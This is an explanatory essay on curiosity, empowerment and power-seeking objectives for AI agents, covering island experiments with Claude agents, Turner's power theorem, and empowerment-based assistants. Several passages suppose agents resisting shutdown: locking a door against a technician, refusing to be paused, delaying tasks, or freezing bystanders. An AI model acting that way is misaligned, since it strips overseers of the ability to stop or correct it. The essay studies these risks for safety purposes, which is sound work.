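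They also experimented. Almost all of them discovered that throwing the rock hard enough creates more cubes, a rule the designers had hidden for them to find. Six discovered that a cube flies much higher when the agent throws it in mid-jump, a rule the designers didn't know about. An AI coding assistant had added it when writing the simulator's code.

To see whether the agents had learned anything useful, Cloos and colleagues gave each of them four tasks, with an hour for each. Thirteen copies that had never been on the island did the same tasks:

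| Task | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build many five-block towers | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar heights, but two agents reached only 4 blocks | Similar heights, all above 4 blocks |
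| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |

The model's weights never changed, so any improvement had to come from the files. Cloos and colleagues tested this by deleting particular beliefs from three agents' notes and running each edited agent five times per task. Without its notes on making cubes with the rock, one agent built two towers on average instead of six, while its other scores stayed the same. Without its notes on throwing in mid-jump, another took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to get a block onto the Spire. But it put more objects on the Spire in a separate task, probably because it went back to placing them by hand. The third had wrongly concluded that it couldn't reliably stack blocks by placing them, and it built taller towers after they deleted that belief.

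The edits are strong evidence that the agents learned from their time on the island. They don't show that choosing freely was the best way to spend it, because no agents spent those 30 hours on set tasks instead.

### The instruction to be curious

The agents had no task, but they had instructions about what kind of agent to be. A file called SOUL.md described Eko as a naturally curious agent that got bored easily and loved exploring and learning. An agent that follows this description will explore, even if it would not have done so without it.

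Other parts of the set-up also encouraged activity. The template for the agents' notes had places for techniques and hypotheses, including what would confirm or refute each hypothesis, which may help explain why the agents ran so many experiments. Whenever an agent stopped, it automatically received a message to continue doing "whatever you want to do". The agents were reset every hour because, without resets, they became less active after several hours and often fell into idle loops.

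Cloos and colleagues ran five more Opus agents without SOUL.md and with a shorter system prompt. They plot how many kinds of activity these agents tried, but don't discuss in the main text how the result compares with the original runs. Because they changed both the file and the prompt, we can't separate the effects of the two. The four later tests included only agents that had the file, so they don't show whether an agent without it would have learned as much.

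The file can't explain everything, though, because the same description of Eko led to very different behaviour in different models. Two smaller Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, also received it. A language model rated how playful each agent's activities were during its first ten hours, without knowing which model had produced them. Opus scored about five times as high as Haiku. Part of that gap may reflect how much each agent did, because the scores were summed over all its activities.

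### An objective or a habit

Nothing in Eko's software calculated a reward for novelty, progress or control. The model may have developed something equivalent during training, but Cloos and colleagues don't identify the mechanism behind its choices. They argue that the agents weren't replaying memorised examples, because the agents learned new things in an unfamiliar world. That rules out simple copying, but a model could also learn general habits from human writing, such as climbing the tallest thing in sight or testing a surprising result, and apply them somewhere new.

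Many of the island activities look like such habits. A reward for control gives an agent no reason to arrange cubes in the shape of Orion, and a reward for learning progress gives it no reason to build a memorial, but human writing contains many examples of constellations and memorials. The agent that drew 25 different figures behaved like one that seeks novelty, but it counted a heart and an anchor as different because those shapes have different meanings for people. People also learn bowling and constellations from one another, so a habit learned from others can still guide what an agent explores. But such habits are weak evidence that language models have an intrinsic objective like the ones researchers write as formulas.

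An experiment could help separate the two explanations. It would give the objects neutral names, such as "object 7" for the Spire, and add a device that produced random results. The agents would receive several descriptions of themselves, including one that didn't mention curiosity. If they left the device once their predictions stopped improving, whatever their description, learning progress would be a good explanation of their choices. If they stopped climbing the Spire once it was renamed, they had probably been following what people usually do with a spire.

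## Should an agent be left to choose its own targets

Suppose the agent in the building has spent a month following its curiosity, and a technician arrives to take the control desk apart for repair. What the agent does next depends on whether its owner uses the intrinsic reward as a temporary means of gathering knowledge or as a lasting aim. In the first case, as with Plan2Explore, the owner switches the reward off, keeps the world model and trains a new policy for whatever people ask. In the second, the agent goes on pursuing the reward alongside people's requests. Curiosity is a lasting aim in LeCun's design, which is why Byrnes objected that such an agent would have a reason to escape a dull assignment.

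An agent with a permanent goal of empowerment has a reason to obstruct the technician. It has 4 bits of control while the desk works, at most 3 bits elsewhere, and none if the technician also switches off the agent. Locking the door would keep its empowerment high, just as walking to the desk did.

### Power as average attainable value

Many researchers expect capable agents with ordinary goals to seek control as well, because control helps with almost any goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave this idea a mathematical form. They define the power of a state as the value an agent could attain from it, averaged over many possible goals:

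$$\text{Power}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\big].$$

Here $R$ is a reward function drawn from some distribution, and $V^*_R(s)$ is the highest total discounted reward the agent could expect from state $s$ if $R$ were its goal. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over where it starts. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

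Suppose the agent in the building makes one choice and lives with the outcome forever, and each outcome's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ such rewards is $n/(n+1)$ on average, which gives:

| Situation | Outcomes to choose from | Empowerment | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 1 | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| Closet | 2 | 1 bit | 0.67 |
| Hallway | 4 | 2 bits | 0.80 |
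| Workshop | 8 | 3 bits | 0.89 |
| Control desk | 16 | 4 bits | 0.94 |

The two measures rank these situations identically, but they can differ in others. Power depends on which goals are averaged. If none of them concerns the position of the slider imagined in the closet, the slider adds to the agent's empowerment but not to its power. Power also depends on the states the agent passes through on the way to a final state. Turner and colleagues compare two states from which an agent can reach equally many final states. From one of them, it can also choose an intermediate state independently of the final one, which gives it more power but, by the usual measure, no more empowerment.

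Their theorem is about what an agent with the best possible policy would do. For example, an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward might have to choose between letting someone switch it off and staying on to choose among the desk's 16 settings. If any 17 different rewards are assigned to the 17 outcomes in every possible order, being switched off gets the highest reward in one seventeenth of the orders, and staying on is best in the rest. More generally, the theorem is that when one set of final outcomes contains a copy of another, at least as many of these rearranged reward functions favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

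The proof assumes a finite world that the agent observes completely, and a perfect policy. It also counts every rearrangement of a reward function equally, whereas designers try to pick a good one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. They also show that seeking power can be a detour. In one of their examples, a state with a power of 0.75 gives access to three final states, and a state with a power of 0.67 gives quicker access to two of the same three, so going to the state with more power is best for only a third of reward functions.

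*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. Tarsney doubts that the claim helps much in predicting an agent's behavior, because one can't always tell which of the agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. He thinks the claim is more predictive for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

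Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it regardless of the consequences. Money would help most people with many of their goals, but they don't rob banks, because they also care about other people and the law. To show that AI would disempower humanity, one would have to show that agents would put power ahead of everything else they value.

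This is a good reply for agents with many goals, but not for an agent whose only reward is empowerment, because it has no other values to restrain it. Thorstad also argues that language models understand instructions too well to pursue a badly stated goal literally. But Thorstad grants that simple, hard-coded rewards can go badly wrong, and an empowerment formula is a reward of this kind.

An agent's strength relative to those around it also matters. Shah and colleagues simulated two mechanically linked pendulums as agents, each seeking its own empowerment. The agents cooperated when they were about equally strong, but otherwise the stronger one dominated. This simulation differs greatly from people interacting with machines, but it gives no reason to expect a much stronger agent to leave people their share of control.

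### Experiments where mistakes matter

Curiosity and novelty are dangerous objectives because their formulas leave out the harm an experiment might do. Suppose an unlabelled switch either floods the workshop or does nothing, and the agent thinks both equally likely. Pressing it yields 1 bit of information, the same as pressing a switch that is equally likely to light a lamp or do nothing. Similarly, if the agent has never visited a state with a broken window, breaking one earns the full novelty bonus.

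Seeking control can be safer here, as it was in Mantiuk and colleagues' world with lava. Turner and colleagues point out that the best policies for most reward functions avoid breaking a vase right away, because breaking it leaves the agent with fewer options.

Rare accidents add up because exploration takes so many steps. Many of Keller and colleagues' agents explored for a million steps. If one action in 10,000 breaks something, an agent that explores for that long will break about 100 things.

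The usual first suggestion is to let the agent explore in simulation, where it can't damage anything real. This works well for learning how a body moves, but less well for learning to act in a building full of people, because a simulator contains only the hazards its designers thought of.

Another answer is to penalise damage, or to limit the agent to safe places or actions. Suppose the agent gains 1 point for each bit of information and loses 5 points for damage. It will still run a 1-bit experiment with a 15% chance of damage, because the expected penalty is only 0.75 points. A constraint that forbids any action with more than a 0.1% chance of damage would rule this experiment out. But the agent has to estimate that chance, and its estimates are least reliable in the unfamiliar situations it seeks out.

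Designers can also stop the intrinsic reward once somebody sets a task. This prevents the reward from conflicting with the task, but it can't undo earlier damage. An agent that could influence when the task arrived would have a reason to delay it, because the task would end its intrinsic reward. Training the agent in short episodes that end regardless of what it does would remove most of that reason.

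### Empowerment as a safety margin

Daubt and Redder (2026), in *C-STEP*, use empowerment to make a moving robot safer while a person still sets its destination. They simulate many paths the robot could take over a short time, roughly as long as it needs to stop from full speed. They then estimate the volume $V$ of the region it can reach without hitting anything. A robot moving fast toward a wall has a small $V$, because most of its possible paths end in a collision. The reward is

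$$r=r_d\,\ln(cV),$$

where $r_d$ rises from 0 to 1 as the robot approaches its destination, and $c$ sets how much room the robot needs. Suppose $r_d$ is 0.5. With $c=1$, the robot earns 0.69 in an open spot where $V$ is 4 and 0.20 in a cramped one where $V$ is 1.5. With $c=0.5$, it earns 0.35 in the open spot and loses 0.14 in the cramped one, so a lower $c$ makes it more cautious.

They tested a simulated drone on 100 maps with obstacles of varying width:

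| Reward | Reached the destination | Average time to clear the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 82% | 6.56 s |
| With empowerment, $c=10$ | 89% | 6.91 s |
| With empowerment, $c=1$ | 92% | 7.77 s |
| With empowerment, $c=0.5$ | 99% | 7.63 s |

The most cautious drone also spent 86% less time within 10 cm of an obstacle. Daubt and Redder tested their reward only in simulation and did not compare it with other safety methods, some of which guarantee that a robot stays within a known safe region. The reward offers no such guarantee, but it gives the drone little reason to seek lasting control because it accounts only for the next moment.

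### Raising people's empowerment

An assistant could instead try to increase the control that people have. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, add the person's empowerment to the assistant's reward:

$$R=R_{\text{original}}+c\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}.$$

The original reward covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and $c$ is the weight on empowerment. The assistant doesn't need to know what the person wants. In one test, four heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person, and the assistant could move them. An assistant that tried to infer the person's goal from two candidates always succeeded when the true goal was among them, but only 55% of the time when it wasn't. It sometimes put a block on the true goal, and the person then waited beside it without giving any further clue. The assistant that raised empowerment succeeded every time, but more slowly than goal inference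 did at its best.

Du and colleagues then had 20 people land a simulated spacecraft with the help of a copilot that couldn't see the landing site. To save computation, they replaced empowerment with the spread of positions the craft could reach. People landed successfully in 33% of attempts when the copilot used this measure and 17% when it didn't. When empowerment was weighted too heavily, the copilot kept the craft hovering instead of letting it land, because landing reduces the craft's options and the formula doesn't measure how well they are used.

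*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) made the idea practical for more complex settings. The method measures effective empowerment, which is the influence of a person's actions given how that person actually behaves. One network predicts future states from the person's action, and another predicts them without it. The difference between the two predictions measures the action's influence. In the cooking game *Overcooked*, the assistant helped a simulated partner score 91 in a cramped kitchen, compared with 69 for an assistant that acted at random and 39 for one that inferred the partner's reward.

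Myers and colleagues also prove that, over long enough horizons, effective empowerment sets a lower limit on the average reward people earn. The proof assumes that people's possible goals are spread evenly over all states, which is rarely true. They give the example of a family that decides to have a child and so has fewer choices of holiday. An assistant that only protected the family's options might hinder that decision.

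*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a language model that helps people write code. The method trains the model to complete only the predictable part of a program and stop where the next step becomes hard to guess, so that the person makes the important decisions. In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. This supports leaving decisions to people, though the method measures how predictable the text is rather than how much control the programmer has.

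### When helping one person disempowers another

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied how an assistant affects a bystander. They generated 400 small grids, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant trained to help only the user. They counted the bystander as disempowered if it had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

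| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered when the assistant raises the user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered when the assistant infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant sometimes stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In one grid, the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant never moved it. That counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box by accident, though many people would call it a failure to help.

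The objection applies to any assistant that serves one person, and these results are worse for goal inference than for empowerment. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander to prevent interference with the user. In another test, they rewarded the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. This increased the bystander's empowerment in about half of the grids where it had fallen, but the user achieved less, so somebody has to decide how much each person's control should count.

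An agent that tries to increase everyone's power could still be dangerous. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes giving AI systems the goal of increasing total human power. It acknowledges that such a system might manipulate people's beliefs or sometimes refuse to be paused, and leaves open whether this would be bad if total human power rose. Refusing to be paused seems unacceptable, because people could not then stop a system that had miscalculated their power.

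### Control without reaching any goal

Even perfect measurement of a person's empowerment wouldn't show whether they can get what they want. In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig worked out how the two are related in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. They compare empowerment with two other measures. Individual power, leaving out an optional exponent, is

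$$\log_2\sum_g C(g),$$

where $C(g)$ is the probability that the person would reach goal $g$ if they tried. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the person's goal and what happens, or how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching. They prove that high individual power guarantees a certain amount of goal revelation, and that goal revelation can never exceed empowerment. Neither guarantee works in reverse.

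In their example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. The assistant can either let the person flip seven switches that serve none of the goals, or freeze the switches and let the person pursue the goals. With the switches, the person can flip one of seven or do nothing at each step, which gives $8^3=512$ possible histories. With the goals, the person can reach one of the four at any of the three steps or reach none, which gives $4\times3+1=13$.

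| The assistant allows | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Goals within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches only | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0 of 4 |
| Goals only | 3.7 bits | 2 bits | 4 of 4 |

An assistant that maximised empowerment would choose the useless switches. Effective empowerment should avoid this mistake, because a person who ignores the switches has no influence through them. But effective empowerment can't detect crossed wires. Suppose a person has two goals and a button for each, and the right button works 90% of the time. If someone swaps the wires, an observer can still tell which goal the person is pursuing, so goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits, but the person never reaches that goal.

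Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a lower limit on goal revelation that an owner could calculate from records of people using a system. The calculation uses how often people reach the goal they are pursuing and how often they would reach it by chance. If these rates are 90% and 25% with four possible goals, goal revelation is at least 1.37 of a possible 2 bits. They recommend the limit only for monitoring, since training a system to raise it would make it less trustworthy. Even for monitoring, the success rate should appear beside it, because the limit would still be 0.42 bits if people never reached the goal they were pursuing but always reached another one.

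### What would make a self-chosen target acceptable

How much evidence an owner needs before letting an agent choose its own targets depends on what the agent could damage. If the agent runs in an isolated simulation, the owner needs very little. If it works in a shared building, the owner needs to know how often it causes harm. If 3,000 independent trials produce no accident, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000. At that rate, an agent that takes 100,000 actions a month could still cause up to 100 accidents a month, so the owner would need far more trials or strict limits on what the agent can touch.

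The owner should also interrupt the agent when it would lose the most intrinsic reward by obeying, such as when it has just reached the desk or is about to finish an experiment. The agent should stop as promptly as one with no intrinsic reward. Some interruptions should come when the agent has no sign that anyone is testing it.

A third test would measure whether people can still do what they want. Visitors and staff, including people the agent isn't serving, would write down their goals before entering the building, and the owner would compare how many they achieved with and without the agent. Asking for goals in advance would keep a designer from counting only the kinds of control that the agent provides.

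Passing these tests once wouldn't be enough, because new abilities can change the result. The disempowerment rate of Yang and colleagues' goal-inferring assistant rose from 58% to 96% when it gained the power to freeze people, though its objective stayed the same. The owner should therefore repeat the tests whenever the agent gains a new tool or a better world model.
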